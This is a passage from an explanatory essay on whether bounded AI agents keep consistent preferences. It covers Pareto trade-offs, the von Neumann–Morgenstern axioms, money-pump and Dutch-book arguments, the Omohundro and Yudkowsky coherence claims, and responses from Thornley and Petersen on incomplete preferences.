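# Can a bounded AI agent keep its value judgements consistent? Trade-offs, coherence arguments and the evidence from learned systems

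## Trade-offs, preferences and what counts as inconsistent

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses between courses of action, such as a person, a company, a warehouse robot or a language model that operates a computer. Most agents have several objectives and too little time, money or energy to achieve them all fully, so they give up some of one thing to get more of another. These trade-offs may be inconsistent. An agent may give up a lot for speed on Monday and refuse to give up a little for it on Tuesday, or choose differently when the same options appear in a different order. Decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, values and choices should fit together, has an exact standard of consistency called expected utility theory. Researchers disagree about whether an agent with limited computation can meet that standard, whether AI systems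 will move towards it as they become more capable, and whether people should want them to.

### One robot, three objectives

A small delivery robot might have a 600 watt-hour battery and work an eight-hour shift on pavements full of pedestrians. It could make a typical delivery in four ways (the figures are illustrative).

| Route | Minutes | Watt-hours | Near-collisions per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
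| Fast | 10 | 60 | 6 |
| Medium | 14 | 40 | 3 |
| Slow | 20 | 30 | 2 |
| Detour | 16 | 50 | 4 |

Driving Fast saves the robot time but uses more battery and is less safe. One charge covers ten Fast deliveries in 100 minutes, or twenty Slow ones in 400. The robot has to make this trade-off because its shift ends; with an endless shift, it could always drive Slow and lose nothing. Industrial control has the same structure. *C-MORL* (2024), a paper on training controllers with several objectives, describes an operator who wants the most useful performance for the least energy.

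Detour is a mistake whatever the robot's priorities, because Medium beats it in every column. Medium *Pareto-dominates* Detour, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An option is *Pareto optimal* if no available option dominates it, and the outcomes of all such options form the *Pareto frontier*. Here the frontier consists of Fast, Medium and Slow. Choosing one of these three avoids waste, but the frontier doesn't determine which one to choose. As *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, no single policy maximises all the objectives at once.

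Choosing a point on the frontier implies an *exchange rate* between time and energy. If we set safety aside, going from Medium to Fast saves 4 minutes and uses 20 more watt-hours, or 5 watt-hours per minute saved. Going from Slow to Medium saves 6 minutes and uses 10 more watt-hours, or about 1.7 per minute saved. A robot that chooses Medium when all three routes are available therefore treats a minute as worth between about 1.7 and 5 watt-hours, whether or not its software contains any such number. More routes would narrow this range, and on a smooth frontier it shrinks to a single value, the slope at the chosen point.

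Engineers often work in the other direction and choose the exchange rate themselves. They give each objective a weight and train the agent on the weighted total, so the ratio of two weights is the exchange rate. Such training aims at a Pareto optimal policy, but some frontiers have points that no fixed weights can reach. Suppose Medium were replaced by a route that takes 16 minutes and uses 45 watt-hours. Neither Fast nor Slow dominates it. But the robot would prefer it to Fast only if it valued a minute at no more than 2.5 watt-hours, and to Slow only if it valued a minute at no less than 3.75, so no fixed rate would put the new route first. A more flexible *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers, still could. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) assumes only that the function rises with each objective, because the people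 who will use a system often cannot write down their utility function in advance.

If the robot's trade-off rates shift for no reason, it can end up worse off on every measure it cares about. Suppose it chooses Fast over Medium in the morning and Slow over Medium in the afternoon, for identical jobs. The two trips take 30 minutes and 90 watt-hours in total. Two Medium trips would have taken 28 minutes and 80 watt-hours, with less risk to pedestrians. Together, the robot's choices amount to a *dominated choice*, one that is worse by its own standards than another that was available. Katja Grace describes the general pattern in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), where she writes that an agent that sometimes works towards an outcome and sometimes against it changes the world less than one that consistently does either. Her example is a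 creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it became more consistent, she thinks, it would be more likely to settle on a single rate, such as exactly twelve, than to acquire a quite different goal.

Neither of the robot's two choices is objectionable on its own, since the axioms below allow it to rank both Fast and Slow above Medium for a single delivery. The waste appears only in the total across the day's deliveries.

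### Preferences and the four axioms

Decision theorists start from *preference*, a comparison between two options. An agent *weakly prefers* A to B if it judges A at least as choice-worthy as B. It is *indifferent* between them if it weakly prefers each to the other, and it (strictly) prefers A if it weakly prefers A to B but not B to A. The options include lotteries, which yield different outcomes with known probabilities. The standard theory puts four conditions on preferences.

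- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Asked about Fast and Slow, the robot ranks them or calls a tie.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. A robot that ranks Medium over Slow and Slow over Detour ranks Medium over Detour.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in preference, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Some chance of a lost parcel, with a punctual delivery otherwise, is exactly as good as a delivery that is certain to be late.
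- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery with A as one prize to the same lottery with B in A's place. A robot that prefers Medium to Fast prefers "Medium on heads, job cancelled on tails" to "Fast on heads, job cancelled on tails".

Preferences that satisfy all four are *coherent*.

Each axiom has critics. Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare any two options, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The answer depends partly on what a preference is. Many economists have held that it is only a disposition to choose, in which case completeness holds automatically, because the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers hold that it is a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent may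 choose without having such a judgement. Continuity implies that someone who prefers $10 to nothing, and nothing to death, would accept a small enough risk of death to gain $10. Many people deny that they would, but they take such a risk when they cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill.

Independence has the best-known counterexample, from the French economist Maurice Allais. Someone chooses between two options before drawing one of 100 tickets. Option one pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. Option two pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on the other 66. Many people take the sure $2,400. If the 66 tickets that pay $2,400 under both options are changed to pay nothing under either, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. The switch violates independence because the change was the same for both options. Some theorists conclude that these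 people are irrational, and others that the axiom is too strong. Others redescribe the outcomes, since winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 may be worse than merely winning nothing.

### What the utility theorem establishes

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that the four axioms are equivalent to a numerical condition. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* on the outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its *expected utility* is at least as high. The expected utility of a lottery is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

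EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

The utilities are derived from the agent's attitude to risk. We can assign utility 0 to a lost parcel and 1 to a punctual one. If the robot is indifferent between a late parcel and a lottery with a 75% chance of a punctual parcel and a 25% chance of a lost one, then a late parcel has utility 0.75. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 does not change any preference. For the same reason, one agent's utilities cannot be compared with another's.

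None of this implies that the agent calculates anything. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that naive applications of decision theory start from utilities and probabilities and work out what to do, whereas the usual justifications start from preferences over acts. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* likewise treats maximising expected utility as a way to assess the results of decision procedures. A coherent robot may run on a lookup table or a few rules, and its code may contain no utility function.

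The theorem also doesn't give a reason to obey the axioms. The main arguments for obeying them rely on money pumps, which are series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss.

Grace, following the AI researcher Rohin Shah, observes that any behaviour is consistent with coherence, because some utility function ranks that exact history above every other. For example, a robot that twitches on the ground all day maximises a utility function that ranks twitching in exactly that way highest. A charge of inconsistency is therefore meaningful only after someone has decided which outcomes to treat as the same and which differences the agent may care about.

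### Telling a tie from a gap

Completeness fails when an agent has a *preference gap*, meaning that it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. From outside, a gap looks just like a tie, since in both cases the agent may take either option. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) points out that if we relabel all the ties of an agent that satisfies expected utility theory as gaps, the result is for practical purposes the same agent.

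We can tell them apart by slightly improving one option. Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a small improvement to the legal career, such as slightly higher pay, would make it better than the musical one, but to many people it plainly does not.

The argument needs only transitivity, in the form that covers ties. Suppose an agent is indifferent between A and B, and prefers A+, which is A with a small addition, to A. Then it must prefer A+ to B. If an agent has no preference between A and B, and prefers A+ to A but not to B, it is not indifferent between A and B, so it has a gap in its preferences. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the Small-Improvement Argument, and her paper *The possibility of parity* (2002) illustrates it with careers in accounting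 and skydiving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published an earlier version, for preferences, in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

The test is less decisive about values than about preferences. One of the careers may be better even though the chooser doesn't know enough to tell which. Or "better" may be vague, like "bald", so that there is no fact about whether one career is better than the other, worse or equally good. Applying the test to an agent's choices also requires evidence that the agent prefers A+ to A, because an addition too small for the agent to register would not change any of its comparisons.

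### Cycles, reversals and variation

Three different patterns all go by the name of inconsistency, and they do not break the same rules.

Preferences form a *cycle* when an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A cycle violates transitivity, and it can occur even if the agent has a firm preference between every pair. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory shows how one might arise. A buyer choosing among three cars compares the first and second on speed, the second and third on safety, and the third and first on beauty, because a different feature stands out each time. The philosopher Larry Temkin and others see no reason why transitivity should hold in such a case. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car cannot depend on which car it is compared with. If the comparison does change something that matters, the description should include the change.

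A *reversal* is a switch caused by something irrelevant. For example, a language model may recommend whichever of A and B the question lists first, or change its answer when someone rephrases the question without altering its content. This does not strictly break any of the four axioms. They constrain a preference relation over options, and they assume that the agent has one such relation however the options are described, which is known as *invariance*. Strict preference, by definition, rules out preferring both A to B and B to A, so the two choices cannot both express one fixed preference relation.

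Whether preferences are inconsistent depends on which differences between options count as irrelevant. Gustafsson discusses someone who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences may not form a cycle, because staying at home may show cowardice when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome. He treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. By this rule, cowardice can plausibly count as a real difference, but an option's place in a list ordinarily can't.

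*Variation between repeated attempts* occurs when an agent is asked the same question in the same words and chooses A on one run and B on the next. Many language models vary by design because they draw each word at random from a set of likely ones. This variation need not violate any axiom. An agent that is indifferent or has a preference gap may pick either option, and an agent with a settled preference may fail to act on it reliably. The four axioms don't include probabilities of choice, so a tester has to add a statistical model before using the answers to test them.

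Skipping that step produces false alarms. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but gives the wrong answer one time in five, independently for each pair. If it is asked about each pair once, its three answers will form a cycle 16 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). An agent that answered at random would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time. A few cycles in a single pass are therefore weak evidence of intransitive preferences.

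### What makes an agent bounded

A *bounded agent* has limited time, memory and computation for each decision. The robot's small battery forces it to make trade-offs, but does not make it bounded in this sense. Even with unlimited computing power, the robot would have to trade speed against energy, though it could then work out the best trade. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* counts every agent with a body as bounded, because its senses, processing speed and memory all have limits.

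The number of possibilities grows quickly with the number of beliefs or decisions. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered a person with 140 logically independent beliefs who wants to be sure that they do not contradict one another. The encyclopedia gives the number of "pairs" of beliefs to check as about 1.4 × 10⁴², which must be a slip, as 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The figure matches 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to assign true or false to all 140 beliefs. Checking pairs would not be enough, because beliefs can be consistent two at a time and still contradict one another as a group. John Pollock made a similar count for plans, in which a week with 300 decisions and two options at each allows 2³⁰⁰ plans, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. These counts do not show that the tasks are infeasible, because a clever method may find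 the best plan without listing the rest. Which problems allow such methods is a question for the theory of computational hardness.

Some philosophers think that the limits of real agents don't change the ideal, and that agents do better the closer they come to it. Others change the standard. Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that an agent should *satisfice*, by setting a threshold for "good enough" and taking the first option that passes it. Someone looking for a flat this way does not have to list every flat in the city or estimate the chance that each will still be free tomorrow. Critics reply that choosing a sensible threshold may take as much work as finding the best flat.

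Satisficing can also make a robot's choices depend on the order of its options. If Medium and Slow both clear the robot's threshold, it drives whichever its map program lists first. An observer who assumes that the robot always picks its favourite will record a preference reversal when only the order has changed.

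## The view that capable agents will have consistent preferences

A robot that drives whichever acceptable route its map lists first loses little by doing so. Other inconsistencies cause larger losses, so some researchers expect capable agents to get rid of them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have made the best-known case for this view. They argue that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes things it wants, and that if the agent is capable enough, it or its developers will notice the waste and remove it. On their view, the agent will then end up behaving as if it maximised expected utility.

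Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that self-improving systems converge on the rational agent of von Neumann's economics. He explained why in a talk that year, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). An AI system that has developed in some complicated way has no obvious reason to obey the axioms that von Neumann and his successors started from, so Omohundro starts from the resources an agent wastes by breaking them. All computation and physical work needs space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). He calls anything that uses up these resources with no benefit, by the agent's own values, a *vulnerability*. An agent with no vulnerabilities, he says, must behave as if it had a utility function for its preferences and probabilities for its beliefs.

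Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, also expects such systems to represent their goals explicitly as utility functions. The utility theorem doesn't require this, since it allows a coherent agent to run on a lookup table. He argues in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a system which expects to modify itself repeatedly needs a clear statement of what the changes are for. Goals also conflict, so a program meant to play both chess and draughts has to decide how much each game matters before it can choose its next move.

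### Paying to go round in a circle

The simplest vulnerability is a preference cycle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay 1 unit of money to swap any option for one it prefers. It starts with A.

1. A trader offers C in exchange for A and 1 unit. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts.
2. The trader offers B in exchange for C and 1 unit. The agent prefers B to C, so it accepts.
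3. The trader offers A in exchange for B and 1 unit. The agent prefers A to B, so it accepts.

The agent now has A again and is 3 units poorer, and the trader can repeat the same offers. If the agent had refused every offer, it would have A and all its money, so its three choices together are dominated.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines a diner who pays a penny to swap mushroom pizza for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom for free. The diner ends with the original slice and one penny less, so a single payment is enough for the argument to work. The argument doesn't establish which preference the diner should give up. Any of the six ways to rank the three toppings without ties would prevent the loss.

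The pump works only if the agent cares about the money, or about something the money could buy. The agent's preferences must also stay the same from one trade to the next, so an agent that just makes occasional mistakes is hard to exploit this way. Finally, the agent must judge each offer separately. An agent that foresees the whole sequence may refuse the first trade, and a trader would need a more elaborate series of offers to exploit it.

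### A consistent price for a life

An agent without cyclic preferences can still waste resources by paying different prices for the same thing. Suppose a hospital spends $2 million to save one life in one ward but refuses to spend $100,000 to save one life in another. If the second ward has 20 such patients, spending the $2 million there would save 20 lives instead of one, so the hospital's choice is dominated if it wants to save as many lives as possible.

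Many people dislike this way of thinking. Yudkowsky describes an experiment from 2000 about a hospital administrator named Robert, who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other hospital needs. Most participants were angry at Robert for even considering the question, but the other uses of the money may save lives too. In Yudkowsky's extension of the story, Robert has $100 million and many options, such as spending $10,000 on hygiene training that would save 100 lives. If Robert cares only about the number of lives saved, and no rearrangement of his budget would save more, then his choices fit a single price per life. He accepts options that cost less than that per life saved and rejects those that cost more.

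Robert never has to think of a price, and his choices may fit a range of prices, just as the delivery robot's choice fitted a range of exchange rates. Large, indivisible options also make his choices harder to match to a price. He can't save 100,000 lives for $200 million, although that is only $2,000 each, because he doesn't have the money.

The hospital example assumes that a life counts equally in both wards. If the first ward treats children and the second treats elderly people, an administrator who values one child's life more than twenty elderly patients' lives has wasted nothing by his own standards. To show waste without assuming how someone values each outcome, we need a pattern of choices that no set of relative values would fit. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples.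 She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples for nothing, whatever she thinks an orange is worth.

Yudkowsky generalises from Alice's case, arguing that if no fixed rates fit an agent's trades, some other set of trades would have left it with more. The argument works best when the agent makes many small choices. For a single delivery, no other route dominated the robot's, which took 16 minutes and 45 watt-hours, although no fixed rate would rank it first. If we again set safety aside, repeating that route for two deliveries is wasteful, because it takes 32 minutes and 90 watt-hours, while one Fast trip and one Slow trip take 30 minutes and the same energy.

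### Risky choices and beliefs

A money pump can also exploit agents that violate the axiom of independence by choosing in the pattern Allais described. In Yudkowsky's version, a player prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut in half. A coin toss will decide whether the game goes ahead. If it does, the player gets $1 million if a switch is set to A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is set to B. The switch starts at A.

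Before the toss, A offers a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, so the player pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the game goes ahead, A offers a certain $1 million and B only a 90% chance of $5 million, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back. If the game is off, the player wins nothing and has lost the first penny. In both cases, the player would have been better off leaving the switch at A.

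These arguments do not cover all four axioms. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest argument involves an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance of a bad outcome, however small. That may be foolish, but it is not a sure loss, because the penny buys a lower risk. Philosophers also dispute the money pump for completeness.

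A parallel argument applies to beliefs. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money however events turn out. Suppose an agent gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails, and values a bet by weighting each payoff by its probability. Someone offers to trade it 0.8 apples, paid whichever way the coin lands, for one of its apples. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts and is certain to lose 0.2 apples. If its probabilities added up to 0.9 instead, it would refuse to trade one apple for a certain 1.1, because it would value them at only 0.99. The agent can avoid both mistakes only if its probabilities for a complete set of exclusive outcomes add up to 1.

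Dutch books can also enforce the rule that the chance of two events is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Suppose the delivery robot puts the chance of rain at 60%, the chance of a late parcel if it rains at 70%, and the chance of both at 20%. The last figure should be 42%. The robot will buy or sell bets at these prices, and a bookmaker arranges three of them:

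- The robot pays $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.
- If it rains, the robot pays $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 if the parcel is late.
- The robot receives $0.20 for a ticket on which it must pay $1 if it rains and the parcel is late.

If it stays dry, the robot loses $0.40. If it rains, it loses $0.10, whether or not the parcel is late.

Real bookmakers do not buy and sell at the same price, and an agent that did would invite bets from people who know more than it does. Yudkowsky concedes this and treats the Dutch book as shorthand for a longer argument that requires only that the agent prefer more apples to fewer.

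### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky thinks that longer argument is the *complete class theorem* of the statistician Abraham Wald, which concerns rules for acting on evidence. Suppose the robot has an ice sensor that is right 80% of the time, whether the pavement is icy or clear. Driving Fast has a loss of 10 on ice and 0 on clear pavement, while driving Slow has a loss of 2 on either. The robot has four simple rules to choose from.

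| Rule | Average loss if icy | Average loss if clear |
|---|---|---|
| Always Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Always Slow | 2 | 2 |
| Slow if the sensor reports ice, otherwise Fast | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Fast if the sensor reports ice, otherwise Slow | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Doing the opposite of what the sensor suggests is worse than following it, whether or not the pavement is icy. None of the other three rules dominates another, and each is best for some probability of ice. Following the sensor has the lowest expected loss if the probability of ice before the reading is between about 6% and 50%. The robot should always drive Fast below that range and always drive Slow above it.

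Wald proved that this holds generally, under certain assumptions. Every rule that no other rule dominates has the lowest expected loss for some assignment of probabilities to the possible states. The geometry is the same as for the Pareto frontier, with states in place of objectives and probabilities in place of weights. Fixed weights can miss points where a frontier curves inward, but an agent that can choose between rules at random can fill in those curves with mixtures of rules, much as the robot did by mixing Fast and Slow trips.

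The theorem compares whole rules, so unlike the money-pump arguments, it does not require a trader or a sequence of offers. It also shows that an agent that avoids dominated rules acts as if it had probabilities and updated them on the evidence, even if it has never estimated a probability.

In its simplest form, the theorem assumes a finite list of states, observations and actions, a known chance of each observation in each state, and an agent that can randomise. It also assumes that every action has a numerical loss in every state, and that the agent judges a rule by its average loss within each state. But a numerical loss is a utility with the sign reversed, and averaging losses is already a way of taking expected utility, so the theorem is a better argument for having probabilities than for having a utility function.

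### What an observer should expect to see

Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* that an agent optimised well beyond an observer's ability will look consistent to that observer. He thinks that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any bounded agent. Neither he nor Omohundro needs to claim that real agents will achieve it.

He reaches it in three steps. First, incoherent preferences lead to dominated behaviour. Second, strong and general optimisation removes dominated behaviour wherever finding a better alternative takes little computation. Third, an agent looks coherent to humans once it has no dominated behaviour that they could have identified. For example, if people can work out in advance that an agent will pay to go round in a circle, a more capable agent can work it out too, and stop. It may still go round in circles too complicated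 for people to recognise.

In Yudkowsky's example of a failure that is hard to avoid, an agent gives a theorem a 30% chance of being true. When asked about the theorem together with a lemma that helps to prove it, the agent sees how a proof might go and gives the pair 50%. An observer would see the agent break a rule of probability without any new evidence from outside, since the theorem and lemma together cannot be more likely than the theorem alone. The agent never held both estimates at once, however. Yudkowsky expects bounded agents to keep having such lapses, but not large ones that humans could specifically predict.

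The claim supports only limited conclusions because it is relative to the observer. An agent that looks flawless to its human developers might look exploitable to another AI system of equal ability.

Yudkowsky himself lists several exceptions. Some highly optimised designs may still be visibly incoherent. There may be an undiscovered decision theory that is better than expected utility. A particular kind of optimisation might leave a particular inconsistency in place, provided that the agent's own reasoning does not lead it to remove the inconsistency either. Some inconsistencies may be harmless, so that removing them would not be worth even a little computation. Finally, developers might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a great deal of hardware and prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents. Such a system could be very capable without being "sufficiently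 optimised" in his sense. He therefore advises against any safety plan that fails catastrophically if advanced agents are not coherent.

Much depends on what does the optimising, and Omohundro relies mainly on self-improvement, which he calls a force of nature and thinks developers could not prevent for long. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that some people want to improve themselves in the way Omohundro describes and others do not, so he needs a reason to think that AI systems would differ from the second group. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a system able to improve itself would have reason to fear the more capable system that resulted, for much the same reasons that people fear capable AI. Omohundro agrees that self-modification is risky, since a small error could permanently change a system's goals, but he expects the system to modify itself carefully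 rather than abstain.

This objection applies less to Yudkowsky's argument, in which developers who see their system waste money may correct it, and training may do the same. Whether training actually makes preferences more consistent is an empirical question.

### Losses without an adversary

A money pump seems to need a trader who knows the agent's preferences and offers exactly the right swaps in the right order. Most agents will never meet such a trader, so it may seem that an agent could keep its cyclic preferences without harm.

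Omohundro replies that an agent can lose resources to its surroundings even when nobody is there to profit. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive round the three cities and waste time and fuel. He also recalls a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. In the pizza example, the penny can stand for the time it takes to move the slices around.

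An agent can also lose resources when its later choices conflict with its earlier ones. The player who pays to move a switch and then pays to move it back has spent money to end up where they started. The delivery robot that drove Fast in the morning and Slow in the afternoon wasted time and energy in a similar way, though nobody had set out to exploit it. Any agent that makes many decisions from one budget is open to such losses.

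So the objection fails as a general defence of inconsistency, but the reply doesn't establish that the losses will be large. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, gives four conditions that must hold before possible losses change an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may involve many preferences and be hard to inspect. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The prospect of loss must move the agent towards coherence, though the agent might instead conclude that losing the money was fine because each exchange was good. And the agent must be able to change its preferences. She concludes that agents face some pressure towards coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

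An agent's incentive to remove a preference cycle can be weak. Suppose it meets the cycle once in 10,000 decisions and loses 3 units of value each time, an average loss of 0.0003 units per decision. If checking for cycles uses 0.001 units per decision, the check uses more than three times what it saves, so the agent does better by its own standards if it leaves the cycle alone. Checking would be worthwhile if it used sufficiently few units or if the cycle came up often enough.

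How often a loss occurs also depends on the agent's environment. Omohundro points out that evolution removes irrational behaviour only in situations that arise, and the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. A weakness that almost never mattered while an agent was developing can cause serious losses when its surroundings change. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to avoid this problem by looking for vulnerabilities in situations they have not met. But that search uses resources too, and he expects a system to eliminate its irrationalities only where doing so is "not too expensive".

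## The view that exploitation arguments do not require a single utility function

Some philosophers and AI researchers accept that a capable agent will avoid sure losses, but deny that it must therefore act as if it had a utility function. Riley Harris's summary of Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* lists three claims that would together let us predict how advanced AI will behave: AI systems will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do. Bales rejects all three, though he thinks that how the argument fails is a useful guide to modelling advanced AI. Whether AI systems will avoid exploitation depends partly on how large and frequent the losses are. The link between avoiding exploitation and maximising expected utility is weakest for agents with preference gaps. Whether we could predict a maximiser's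 behaviour depends on what its utility function can range over.

### What the cited theorems establish

Writers on AI safety often refer to "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that an agent either maximises expected utility or throws away something it wants. The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the results they usually cite and argued that none of them shows this.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
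|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent satisfies the four axioms if and only if some utility function represents its preferences | Any link to dominated choices |
| Savage's theorem, Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Similar equivalences from other axioms; Savage's also derives the agent's probabilities | Any link to dominated choices |
| Dutch book theorems | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose | Any constraint on preferences |
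| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | Every undominated rule for acting on evidence maximises expected utility for some probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete, which the theorem assumes |

Money-pump arguments link the axioms to losses, but Thornley points out that they need substantive assumptions about how agents choose, and that these may be false. The dispute is partly about the word "theorem", since anyone could list the assumptions as premises and prove the conclusion from them. It matters more whether the assumptions would be true of a capable AI system.

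The weak point in the exploitation argument is completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Thornley says that Omohundro overlooked this axiom in 2007 and so assumed that an agent without preference cycles ranks all its options in a single order. But an agent that prefers A+ to A, and doesn't rank B against either, has no preference cycle and still doesn't rank all its options in a single order.

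### Losing money through a gap

Suppose an agent owns a painting and $10. It prefers having both (A+) to having the painting alone (A), but it does not rank a piano (B) against either. A trader makes two offers, and the agent knows about both in advance.

1. The trader offers the piano for the painting and the $10. The agent doesn't prefer what it has, so it may accept.
2. The trader offers the painting for the piano. The agent doesn't prefer the piano, so it may accept again.

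If the agent accepts both offers, it has the painting without the $10, when it could have kept both. Unlike an agent with cyclic preferences, it is free to refuse either offer. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls such a pump *non-forcing* and says it would be a poor scheme for an exploiter. If the agent stops after the first offer, the trader has merely swapped a piano for a painting and $10.

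Thornley proposes that the agent never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A+ when it accepted the piano, and A is worse than A+, so under this rule it refuses the second offer and keeps the piano. It has no preference for the painting over the piano, so refusing doesn't conflict with its preferences.

Thornley shows that the rule never forces the agent to choose something it likes less, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The rule would be less attractive if it did. Suppose the agent turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. Because it can see ahead, it does so only if at least one of Y and Z isn't worse than X. Now suppose the rule excludes Y for being worse than X, and the agent is left with Z although it prefers Y. Then it prefers X to Y and Y to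 Z, so by transitivity it prefers X to Z. Both Y and Z are therefore worse than X, so the agent would not have turned X down.

An agent with a gap may also miss a sure gain. Suppose it starts with only the painting and can swap it for the piano, then swap the piano for the painting and $10. If it refuses the first swap, it ends up $10 worse off than it could have been. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, Thornley extends the rule to cover this case. He describes the agent with several utility functions instead of one, and the agent prefers one option to another only when the functions agree.

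| | Painting (A) | Painting and $10 (A+) | Piano (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First utility function | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Second utility function | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Here both functions rank A+ above A, but they rank the piano differently. Under what Thornley calls the *Caprice Rule*, the agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well on every function and better on at least one, then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. Keeping A does worse on both functions than trading up to A+, so the agent makes at least the first trade.

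A set of utility functions is a natural way to describe an agent that cannot rank some pairs of options. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) removes completeness from a standard set of axioms and finds that a set of expected utilities represents preferences that satisfy the remaining axioms. The agent's preferences may therefore be quite orderly, even though no single utility function captures them.

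Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a more general proof. Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even where its preferences would permit it to. Under Petersen's proposed rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, the agent first discards any plan that is worse than another available plan, and any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It may then pick any remaining plan that was not already worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage.

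The proof requires that the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and one is strictly better, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity. The agent must also face finitely many possible choices and chance events and know their structure, and Petersen assumes it has precise probabilities. If the agent chooses the best plan afresh at each step, the chance of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. That restriction is unnecessary if the agent reasons backwards from its later choices.

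### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson agrees that the two-step pump fails as an exploitation scheme, but he uses it to build one that works. He argues that accepting both of the trader's offers is irrational, so one of the two steps must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then the agent can no longer get the painting with the $10 and picks between two options that it doesn't rank. So it must be the first, and because the rationality of a step can't depend on what the agent does later, the first step is irrational even if the agent goes on to keep the piano.

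This gives a principle of precaution: an agent should not pass up an option for a later choice that could leave it with something worse but not with anything it prefers to that option. Suppose the agent owns the painting and has some cash, and gaining or losing a dollar or two would not give it a preference between the painting and the piano. A trader makes up to four offers and leaves as soon as the agent accepts one.

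1. The agent pays $1 and keeps the painting.
2. The agent pays $2 and keeps the painting.
3. The agent swaps the painting for the piano.
4. The agent swaps the painting for the piano and pays $1.

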